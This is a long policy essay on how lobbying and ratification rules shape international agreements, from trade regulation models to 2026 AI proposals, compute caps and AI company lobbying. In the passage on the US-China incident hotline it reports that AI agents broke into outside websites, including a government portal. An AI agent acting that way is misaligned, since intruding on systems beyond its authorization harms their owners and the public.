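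Negotiators can prevent this by making the threshold depend on who ratifies. The international whaling convention needed only six ratifications, but as Kohnz notes, these had to include the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including enough industrialized countries to account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

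Such a rule gives the required countries more power. In the example, requiring the large country lowers the adoption probability from 68% to 49% and raises the chance that the large country is pivotal from 35% to 82%. The chance for each of the other countries falls to 17%. Lobbies on both sides have good reason to concentrate on the large country, and its government can also ask for better terms. After the United States decided not to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining industrialized countries could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

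Requiring US ratification is especially risky for an environmental agreement. In *Signed but not ratified*, Bang observes that US presidents have signed several environmental treaties that could not win Senate ratification. The gain from requiring a large country to ratify depends on what the others could achieve without it. If their emissions cuts are useful on their own, or if early ratifications would persuade the large country to join later, the lower threshold is better. If polluting industries would move to the country that stayed out, the others would bear the costs for little benefit. There is some evidence of this under the Kyoto Protocol. Bellelli and colleagues cite an estimate by Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) that the carbon emitted in making committed countries' imports rose by 8%.

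## Agreements on regulation and the interests of producers in different countries

An emissions limit in one country can help polluting firms in another, because it raises their competitors' costs. But domestic and foreign suppliers both have to meet a rule on what shops may sell. Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, use this difference to work out when agreements on regulation do more harm than good. In their model, as in *Protection for Sale*, producers lobby the governments that negotiate.

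Trade agreements increasingly cover domestic regulation as well as tariffs. *The Political Economy of Deep Integration* (Maggi and Ossa, 2021), a review of research on such agreements, cites World Bank data showing that the average number of provisions per agreement rose from 11 for those signed between 1990 and 1994 to 23 for those signed between 2010 and 2015.

### Product standards and process standards

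Product standards, such as emissions limits for cars and safety rules for toys, restrict the characteristics of goods sold in a country, wherever firms make them. Process standards, such as pollution limits for factories, restrict how firms produce things on a country's own territory. In *Harmonizing welfare and externalities*, Geng and Park (2023) define product standards as those that address harm from consumption and process standards as those that address harm from production. A ban on selling goods made with child labor fits neither definition neatly, because it applies to sales in one country but concerns production in another.

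Suppose toys sell for $10 on the world market before any safety costs, and one small country's safety rules add $2. Toymakers can get $10 elsewhere, so they will not sell in that country for less than $12, and its consumers bear the whole cost. If the country loosens its rules so that they add only $1, the price there falls to $11 and people buy more toys. The extra demand raises the world price very slightly, which helps toymakers everywhere, but the country's own toymakers gain too little to make lobbying for looser rules at home worthwhile. If all countries loosened their rules together, the world price would rise noticeably, so toymakers everywhere would like an agreement to do that.

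Suppose steel sells for $500 a ton everywhere, and a country's pollution rules cost its steelmakers $50 a ton. The steelmakers can't charge more, because buyers would switch to foreign steel, so they keep $450. If looser rules cut the cost to $30, they keep $470 and produce more. The extra steel lowers the world price slightly, which hurts steelmakers abroad. Each country's steelmakers therefore want loose rules at home and strict rules everywhere else.

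Both examples assume that a country treats domestic and foreign goods alike. A product rule that applied only to imports would work like a tariff, and foreign producers would oppose it.

### How a joint choice weighs welfare and profits

A country's welfare, W, includes its producers' profits, π. Lobbying leads the government to give those profits an extra weight, γ, which equals 1/a in the notation of *Protection for Sale*.

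A government acting alone will loosen a standard if

ΔW + γΔπ > 0

Governments that negotiate can compensate each other, so Maggi and Ossa assume that they choose whatever is best for them in total. With asterisks for the rest of the world, they will loosen the standard if

ΔW + ΔW* + γΔπ + γ*Δπ* > 0

Negotiating thus brings both the welfare of people abroad and the political influence of producers abroad into the decision. The table uses invented numbers, with γ equal to 1 everywhere, to show how this can reverse a decision.

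| Effect of loosening one country's standard | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| Home welfare | −5 | −5 |
| Home profits | 0 | 10 |
| Welfare abroad | 1 | 1 |
| Profits abroad | 8 | −8 |
| Total for the home government alone | −5, so it keeps the standard | 5, so it loosens the standard |
| Total for all governments | 4, so they loosen the standard | −2, so they keep the standard |

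Welfare abroad rises slightly in both columns. A looser product standard raises the world price, so people abroad buy less of a harmful product. A looser process standard lowers the world price, so factories abroad produce and pollute less.

Loosening either the product standard or the process standard lowers world welfare by 4. The agreement causes this loss with the product standard, where governments acting alone would avoid it, but prevents it with the process standard. Tariff talks are more like the process case, because exporters lobby against the firms that compete with imports. Maggi and Ossa find that tariff agreements raise world welfare unless they lead to large import subsidies.

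### A numerical case of each

Maggi and Ossa's formulas become simple if all countries are identical and demand and supply are equally sensitive to price. Let x be the pollution that a standard allows per unit, so a higher x means a looser standard. Complying costs 1/x per unit, and each unit of pollution does harm worth 1. With suitable units, once every country has the same standard, the quantity sold, producers' profits and consumers' gains are all equal to

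q = 100 × e^(−1/(2x))

Welfare is profits plus consumers' gains minus the harm, or

W = q × (2 − x)

A country that sets a product standard alone weighs cheaper goods against more pollution. Loosening the standard slightly saves consumers 1/x² per unit. It adds 1 per unit in harm because the goods are dirtier, and another 1/x because people buy more of them. The country stops loosening where these balance:

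1/x² = 1 + 1/x, or x² + x = 1

This gives x = 0.62. Lobbying has no effect on it, because the country cannot raise the price its own producers receive.

When a country sets a process standard alone, the savings go to its producers, so the government multiplies them by 1 + γ:

x² + x = 1 + γ

If γ is 4, x is 1.79, which is much looser.

Governments that choose together maximize W + γπ, which equals q × (2 + γ − x). The best choice satisfies

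x² + x/2 = 1 + γ/2

With γ = 4, this gives x = 1.5 for both kinds of standard, because when every country has the same rule, prices adjust until producers and consumers share the cost in the same way. The agreement loosens the product standard from 0.62 and tightens the process standard from 1.79. The level that maximizes welfare is 0.78, so both agreements leave the standard too loose.

The table shows each country's welfare at different strengths of lobbying.

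| Extra weight on profits, γ | Product standard set alone | Process standard set alone | Agreement on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.5 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 15.8 | 35.8 |

Without lobbying, both agreements raise welfare. Governments acting alone are slightly too strict, because they ignore the small benefit that looser standards bring to people abroad. With strong lobbying (γ = 4), the product agreement cuts welfare from 61.5 to 35.8, while the process agreement more than doubles it from 15.8.

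Maggi and Ossa prove that this pattern holds more generally. Product agreements raise welfare if lobbies are weak enough and lower it if they are strong enough. Process agreements raise welfare at both extremes but may lower it in between, because a moderate amount of lobbying can already correct the excess strictness of governments acting alone. An agreement then loosens the standard too far, as in the row for γ = 0.5.

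In this example, the product agreement becomes harmful when γ exceeds about 0.85 or, equivalently, when *a* is below about 1.2. Estimates of *a* from US trade barriers are near 60, which would put γ at about 0.02. Both agreements would then be mildly beneficial. Other assumptions about demand and harm would change the threshold, and lobbies may have more influence over technical rules that few voters follow. Still, those estimates give little reason to expect the harmful case.

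If governments can also tax consumption, the threshold for product standards disappears. Each country can then deal with the harm perfectly well alone, so an agreement shaped by any amount of lobbying makes things worse. The case against product agreements is weaker when countries are large, because a large country can raise the world price by loosening its own rules, so strong lobbies would make its standards too loose even without an agreement.

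Many agreements cover both product and process standards. Maggi and Ossa find that such an agreement moves the two in opposite directions, and that when lobbies are strong, it loosens product standards and tightens process standards. The agreement then lowers welfare if production does little harm relative to consumption, and raises it if the reverse is true.

### Industries with foreign owners

The favorable result for process standards depends on who owns the firms. A government gains less from loose rules if much of the extra profit goes to foreigners. If residents own a share θ of their country's industry, the process standard it chooses alone satisfies

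x² + x = θ × (1 + γ)

When γ = 4 and foreigners own half of each industry, a government acting alone sets x at 1.16 instead of 1.79. Governments acting together still choose 1.5, because they do not care which of their residents own which firms. The agreement therefore loosens the standard, and welfare falls from 54.7 to 35.8. In this example, the process agreement becomes harmful once foreigners own more than a quarter of each industry.

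Maggi and Ossa conclude only that foreign ownership reduces the gains from an agreement, or adds to the losses, when lobbies are strong. The example suggests that foreign ownership can overturn the main result for process standards. This matters because most firms that lobby on US trade agreements are multinationals.

### Business alliances and public opposition

The best-documented case of producers cooperating across borders is the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed agreement between the United States and the European Union. Maggi and Ossa's review describes research by the political scientist Alasdair Young, who found almost no business opposition to the talks. US and European associations in industries such as cars, chemicals and insurance submitted joint proposals for reducing regulatory barriers. Business groups on the two sides opposed each other only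 in agriculture.

These alliances show that producers' interests can align, but not that the result would have been harmful. Maggi and Ossa point out that joint lobbying is harmful when it seeks looser standards. They add that powerful lobbies should also support process agreements, which restrain foreign competitors. The numerical case casts doubt on this, because the process agreement lowers each industry's profits from 75.6 to 71.7. Producers gain from stricter rules abroad but lose more from stricter rules at home. Business support for TTIP is therefore somewhat better evidence of a deal on product standards than the review implies.

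The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a US advocacy group, argues that multinationals used earlier regulatory cooperation to weaken rules on rail safety, workplace hazard labels and chemicals in sunscreen. The sunscreen case, at least, concerns a product standard, as the theory would predict. But the IATP opposes such cooperation and has reason to choose the worst examples, so these cases are weak evidence of the average effect.

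Citizens also organized, which the model rules out. More than 3 million Europeans signed on to a campaign against TTIP, and an estimated 250,000 people marched in Berlin in 2015 against TTIP and the European Union's agreement with Canada. The Belgian region of Wallonia nearly stopped the Canadian agreement by opposing its ratification. Young attributes the stronger reaction in Europe to its stricter rules. American consumer groups could hope that a compromise would tighten US standards, but European groups expected any compromise to loosen theirs.

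Maggi and Ossa doubt that such calculations explain everything. They cite research on the Brexit referendum, which found that areas hit by Chinese imports were more likely to vote to leave the European Union even though the Leave campaign favored free trade. National identity and distrust of large companies may lead people to oppose an agreement however much its terms are softened.

Nobody has yet measured how much lobbying changes the welfare effects of agreements on regulation, and the review lists this as an open question. The closest estimate it describes is by Mei (2019), who calculated that fully efficient negotiations over product standards would raise real incomes by 12.6% on average. This figure is an upper bound, and it relies on a crude measure of standards based on how much trade they cover.

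### Firms that want stricter rules

Maggi and Ossa treat each country's industry as a single group that prefers looser product standards. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, allow firms to differ in productivity and lobby in either direction. Complying with a regulation often has a fixed cost, which a large firm can bear more easily. If a rule costs every firm $1 million a year but drives out small competitors, and the largest firm earns an extra $3 million in profit from their customers, that firm gains $2 million. Macedoni and Weinberger derive the conditions under which large firms support regulation for this reason.

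ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, illustrates this with the 2009 debate over letting the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, backed the bill. Its smaller rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fiercely opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act."

Large firms do most of the lobbying on US trade agreements, which could change the prediction for product standards. If the largest firms in every country wanted stricter rules, their interests would still align, but they would push to tighten standards. The resulting agreement could be too strict, or it could protect consumers at the expense of small firms.

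Firms may also have to pay to make different versions of a product for different countries. Maggi and Mrázová (2024), in *Harmonization...What Else?*, add this cost to a model of countries that want different standards. They find that countries may adopt the same standard even without an agreement, and that this can be inefficient. An agreement might then do the most good by keeping standards different. They find only limited support for the popular view that corporate lobbying leads to harmful harmonization. This does not contradict the 2023 result, which concerns how strict standards are rather than whether they match. Different criticisms of these agreements therefore need separate arguments.

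### Adding an uncertain ratification vote

In Maggi and Ossa's model, an agreement takes effect as soon as governments conclude it. In a footnote to the 2020 version, they consider whether lobbies that expect to lose might oppose joining. They answer that a government could sign without them, since governments and lobbies together gain from the agreement. A ratification vote weakens that answer because it gives the lobbies another chance to block the agreement.

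The rest of this calculation is an inference from their model, not a result they prove. It assumes that γ is 4, so a is 0.25, and that each of the two agreements fails unless this country ratifies it. Under the product agreement, producers gain 27.1 and everyone else loses 52.8. Under the process agreement, producers lose 4.0 and everyone else gains 24.0. The acceptance rule from *Protection for Sale*, with a random shock of scale 10, gives the country's chance of ratifying each agreement.

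| Agreement | Who lobbies | Support | Chance of ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product standards | Producers only | 20.7 | 89% |
| Product standards | Producers, and groups representing half of everyone else's losses | −5.7 | 36% |
| Process standards | Producers only | 1.0 | 53% |
| Process standards | Producers, and groups representing half of everyone else's gains | 13.0 | 79% |

The harmful agreement is much more likely to pass than the beneficial one if only producers lobby, but less likely if consumer and environmental groups lobby too. By this reasoning, public campaigns like the one against TTIP could make ratification a useful check on product agreements and help process agreements pass.

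The first part of that conclusion depends on the lobbying model. In the parallel contest, b is the rate at which the government's lean turns into a head start. If b is 0.5 and only producers lobby, the chance of ratification is 66% for the product agreement and 79% for the process agreement. Producers with only 4.0 at stake spend little against a government that leans the other way.

The table also holds the terms of the agreement fixed, but negotiators who expected a difficult vote might choose a stricter product standard to reduce public opposition, or a looser process standard to satisfy industry.

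Staying out is attractive to a country if the agreement would take effect without it. A small country cannot affect the world price, so its government does best by keeping the standard it would choose alone, even when other countries have an agreement. Its producers would benefit from looser product standards abroad whether or not it ratified, so they would have no reason to lobby for ratification. With a process agreement, they would have a strong reason to lobby against ratification, because staying out would let them keep loose rules at home while foreign competitors faced stricter ones. Both kinds of agreement among small countries would therefore need a high ratification threshold.

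Uncertainty about the harm from pollution could matter as much as uncertainty about the vote. The model assumes that everyone knows how much damage each unit of pollution does. If governments choose their standards believing that the damage is 1, but it is really 0.5, the product agreement raises welfare from 75.3 to 89.6 instead of lowering it. Legislators who disagree about the damage could therefore disagree about whether the same agreement is harmful, even if none of them cares about lobbying. Lobbies would also have a reason to spend money on changing those beliefs, which the model leaves out.

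## Proposed AI agreements, their routes to adoption and the lobbying around them

The first legally binding treaty on AI has been open for signature for more than two years but has not entered into force. Other proposals would go much further and include joint testing rules for the United States and China, limits on computing power or a ban on the most powerful systems, but none has an agreed text. AI companies spent record amounts on US politics in 2026. As far as the records show, nearly all of it went toward influencing American laws and elections.

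### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limit on computing power.

According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to its AI convention to 21. Fifteen are Council of Europe member countries. The other six are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States, which signed under President Biden. China has not signed. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe announced that the EU had completed it on 15 May.

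According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Even if the EU counts toward the five, four others must ratify, and the EU cannot count toward the three because it is not a Council of Europe member. No EU country has signed separately, so the likeliest sources of those three ratifications are the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. If the last ratification needed arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027.

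Shallow terms may make approval of an agreement more likely, but they have not made it fast. The EU took 20 months to ratify a convention that required little of it. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures," and the EU said it would rely on its existing AI Act and other EU law, so ratification changed very little for European companies.

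### Proposals for a US-China agreement on testing

Seventeen Democratic senators asked President Trump on 23 September 2026 to seek a formal agreement with China on AI safety, the day before he was due to discuss AI with President Xi Jinping in Washington. In a letter led by Senator Chris Van Hollen and described in IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they called for common rules for testing advanced models, human control over autonomous weapons and other systems, and technical ways to check that both countries were complying. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

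The senators compared the task with US-Soviet negotiations over nuclear arms, which produced agreements with verification despite deep distrust. They thought safeguards were inadequate in both countries. The United States had a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applied those rules. They did not want talks with China to delay stronger rules at home.

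The 17 senators who signed the letter, none of them Republican, are about a quarter of the 67 needed to approve a treaty when all 100 vote. But they asked for negotiations, so their number is a poor guide to how many senators would vote for a particular text. A group of House Democrats had sent a milder letter on 18 September calling for sustained dialogue. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was meanwhile pressing Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which the United States can do without China's agreement.

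### Calls to ban superintelligence

Some politicians and campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone builds it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a US-China treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. His model was the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Later that month, Sanders and other lawmakers introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

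In the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a wider ban on superintelligence development. Each member country would stop such development on its own territory. If someone outside the member countries tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, export controls or shared intelligence. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building such a system. A government that believed this would have no reason to free ride, but one that expected to control the technology, or doubted that it was coming, would see the choice differently.

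Miotti says more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and Canada have called for binding limits, up to a ban. In the United States, supporters of a ban include Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

In November 2026 the European Parliament also voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that includes a call for an international agreement modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Most of the resolution concerns AI in European elections and public administration, so the vote is weak evidence of support for that call. The resolution does not oblige the EU to negotiate.

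### Proposals to cap or monitor compute

Many proposals for international rules focus on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and a regulator can count the operations a training run uses.

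Some domestic rules already use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training above a threshold, but Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on companies' own figures.

The international proposals that Ansari reviews are more ambitious. Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button," with chip registries and built-in limits that would stop chips from working after a set number of operations. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty under which countries would verify one another's compliance.

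Ansari examined 20 technical ways of enforcing such rules and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records already show who is using large numbers of chips, but only within each company. Electricity use can reveal a large data center, but it cannot alone show whether the center is training AI or, for example, simulating the climate. Chips that securely count and limit their own operations would be more informative, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop them and that the new chips would take another four years to spread, so full coverage would take roughly five to eight years.

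Miotti is more confident about enforcement, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to make them, and large data centers are visible by satellite. This would help inspectors find where a violation could happen, but they would still need something like Ansari's chip counters to know what a data center was doing. Miotti and Ansari both expect monitoring to become harder as more countries learn to make advanced chips or as better algorithms reduce the computing power developers need.

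### What Trump and Xi agreed

At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was to take place no later than November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same two outcomes in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither account mentions common testing rules, inspections or limits on compute.

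The US-China hotline could prevent a misunderstanding. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government portal. If American agents did the same to a Chinese system, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But the hotline's value depends on details the governments have not published. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

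Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the closest the administration came to what the 17 senators wanted, though an exchange would not oblige either country to adopt the practices. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. An unwritten understanding needs no ratification, but it also leaves no text for checking either country's conduct.

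Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, their next opportunity to discuss AI in person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The two governments' public positions

Trump opposes slowing AI down and setting international rules for it. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterward, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes," and that he did not want the two countries to open up their AI work to each other. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also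 said that AI had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful."

China's public statements are more supportive of international cooperation. Xi called in September for AI to remain under human control. In November he urged China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. But none of these statements endorses a pause, outside inspection or a cap on compute.

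China's sharpest objections are to American chip controls. In September its commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize computing power. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. A proposal to monitor compute therefore concerns a subject the two governments already openly dispute.

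### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page accord contains voluntary commitments by companies, though Trump called it "morally binding." No foreign government or Chinese developer signed it.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* examines the pact's wording from the viewpoint of a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so a company could adopt none of them without breaking its word. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

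The administration has since added dates. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Outsiders will now be able to check whether each company has an auditor, which the original text did not allow. But the commitments remain voluntary, and a later administration or a company's new management could drop them.

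### Who would have to approve each agreement

In the United States, an AI agreement's legal form would determine whether it needed approval from the Senate, both houses of Congress or only the President. Whatever the agreement's form, a ban or cap that bound private companies would probably need new legislation.

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides on treaties and important agreements. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements. The Standing Committee seldom opposes the country's leaders, so most of the uncertainty is about whether those leaders would sign an agreement and then comply with it.

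The Council, which represents national governments, concludes agreements for the EU, usually after the European Parliament consents. The Parliament voted for the Council of Europe convention on 11 March 2026, two months before the EU ratified it, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It*. Member countries keep responsibility for national security, so an agreement that also covered it would need approval in those countries.

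The table applies these general rules to each instrument.

| Instrument | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement on testing, or a mutual pause | Senate or both houses if binding on companies; otherwise possibly the President alone | Standing Committee, or State Council for a lesser agreement | No approval needed |
| Treaty banning superintelligence or capping compute | Two thirds of the Senate, and probably a new law | Standing Committee | Council and Parliament, and probably each member country |
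| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Ratified in May 2026 |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | President alone | Government alone | No approval needed |
| White House Accord | Signed; no ratification needed | Not involved | Not involved |

In the United States, the instruments that needed no legislative vote advanced furthest in 2026, and they also require the least of companies.

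### Federal lobbying by AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a report by the US watchdog group POGO. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

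The companies themselves reported a lower total for the quarter, $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two used the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they do not clearly explain the $1.7 million gap.

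The next table combines the reported amounts with the subjects listed by Infobae and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Main subjects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, responsible AI design, quantum computing, 6G networks |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Children's online safety, export controls, data centers' electricity costs, the order renaming AI |
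| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Copyright, security tests for advanced models, safety oversight, antitrust protection for sharing information |

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly the same as in earlier years. In those six months, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. The newer companies account for the growth. The totals for Meta, Google and Microsoft also cover many subjects that have little to do with AI.

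The lobbying concerns American policies. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, according to a count that POGO cites. Export controls affect other countries, but they are not international agreements, because the United States sets them alone and can change them without a partner's consent, as it did on 16 November. A company that lobbies against chip controls may simply want to sell more chips to China, and its lobbying reports would not show whether it would support a treaty on compute.

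### Spending on the 2026 elections

AI money in the elections came mainly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports candidates who favor a single national framework for AI. Public First formed some months later to oppose it and favors stricter rules. A central dispute is whether federal law should override state laws on AI.

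*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and that the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit connected with the network, on condition that it not use the money for elections, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026).

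Sledge analyzed federal campaign records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to a summary of that analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI bill. Bores lost his congressional primary in June.

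The two sides were much more evenly matched than the lobbies on bills to ratify US trade agreements, where manufacturing firms outspent unions by 58 to 1. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million in the primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. That would leave about $23 million for Public First, if both sources count the networks' affiliates in the same way. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules, so the true balance may be less even than the reported figures suggest.

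Spending by the two networks fell to about $8.5 million before the general election, and only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested races. Arab48 reports that Sledge's analysis links the retreat to public opposition to data centers and concern about jobs. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said support from AI committees would make them less inclined to back a candidate. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

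Leading the Future's Republican committee lost close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants tighter rules, spent more than $1 million opposing two House candidates, one of them the Republican in Montana, and both lost. These results are weak evidence of whether the money worked or backfired, because Republicans did badly across the country. Committees also choose where to spend, as in lobbying on trade bills. Leading the Future put most of its general election money behind candidates who were expected to win, so its overall win record would overstate its influence.

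### Where companies and campaign groups stand

AI companies disagree about how strict domestic rules should be, and few have taken a clear position on binding international ones. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Public First's spending shows that this is an exaggeration, and POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight.

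Amodei has come closest to supporting a slowdown. In a September essay, he backed calls to "hit the brakes" in certain ways. He told CBS News that the hardest problem was what to do if China would not honor a slowdown. His support therefore depends partly on what China does, which makes an international agreement more relevant to him than to someone who would slow down regardless.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a November essay that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than people. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave their default path, but he named no treaty or law. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

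OpenAI lobbied on oversight of AI safety and on legal protection for companies that share safety information with competitors. Companies might need that protection to coordinate a slowdown themselves, but they could also use it for narrower cooperation, such as warning one another about security flaws. Brockman's donations don't reliably show the company's position on either issue, because he and his wife gave the money personally.

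All six signatories of the White House Accord accepted voluntary audits. This does not show that they would accept compulsory audits, let alone audits by a foreign government. A company might sign because it wants stricter rules, or because it hopes a voluntary promise will make stricter rules seem unnecessary.

### How little is known about lobbying on international agreements

The published accounts of the companies' third-quarter reports mention no lobbying on the Council of Europe convention, a ban on superintelligence, or a US-China agreement. The closest activity they mention is OpenAI's contact with the State Department. But the subjects listed for OpenAI concern security tests, oversight, copyright and antitrust law, and the accounts do not link any of them to international negotiations.

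This silence is weak evidence that companies are indifferent. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues could measure lobbying on trade agreements because firms named the bills that would ratify them. No such bill exists for an AI agreement, and a lobbying report entry such as "AI safety oversight" could cover domestic rules, international rules or both. The news accounts summarize only a few companies' reports, and a search of all the filings for references to treaties, the Council of Europe or talks with China might find more. US reports also omit whatever companies tell officials in Beijing or Brussels.

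Much of the recorded advocacy for international limits is instead public, in essays, open letters and campaigns by groups such as ControlAI. Barrett's report on Sanders's bill also mentions technology chief executives who were urging the United Nations to act. Public appeals state a position more clearly than lobbying reports do, but they include no spending figures, so readers cannot tell from them how much a company would spend to get an agreement or stop one.

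Domestic lobbying may still affect an international agreement before anyone signs it. A later agreement with China on testing advanced models would require fewer changes from American companies if Congress had already made them test, and more if Congress had overridden state laws without replacing them. The candidates who won in November 2026 will sit in the Congress that would vote on any agreement submitted in the next two years.

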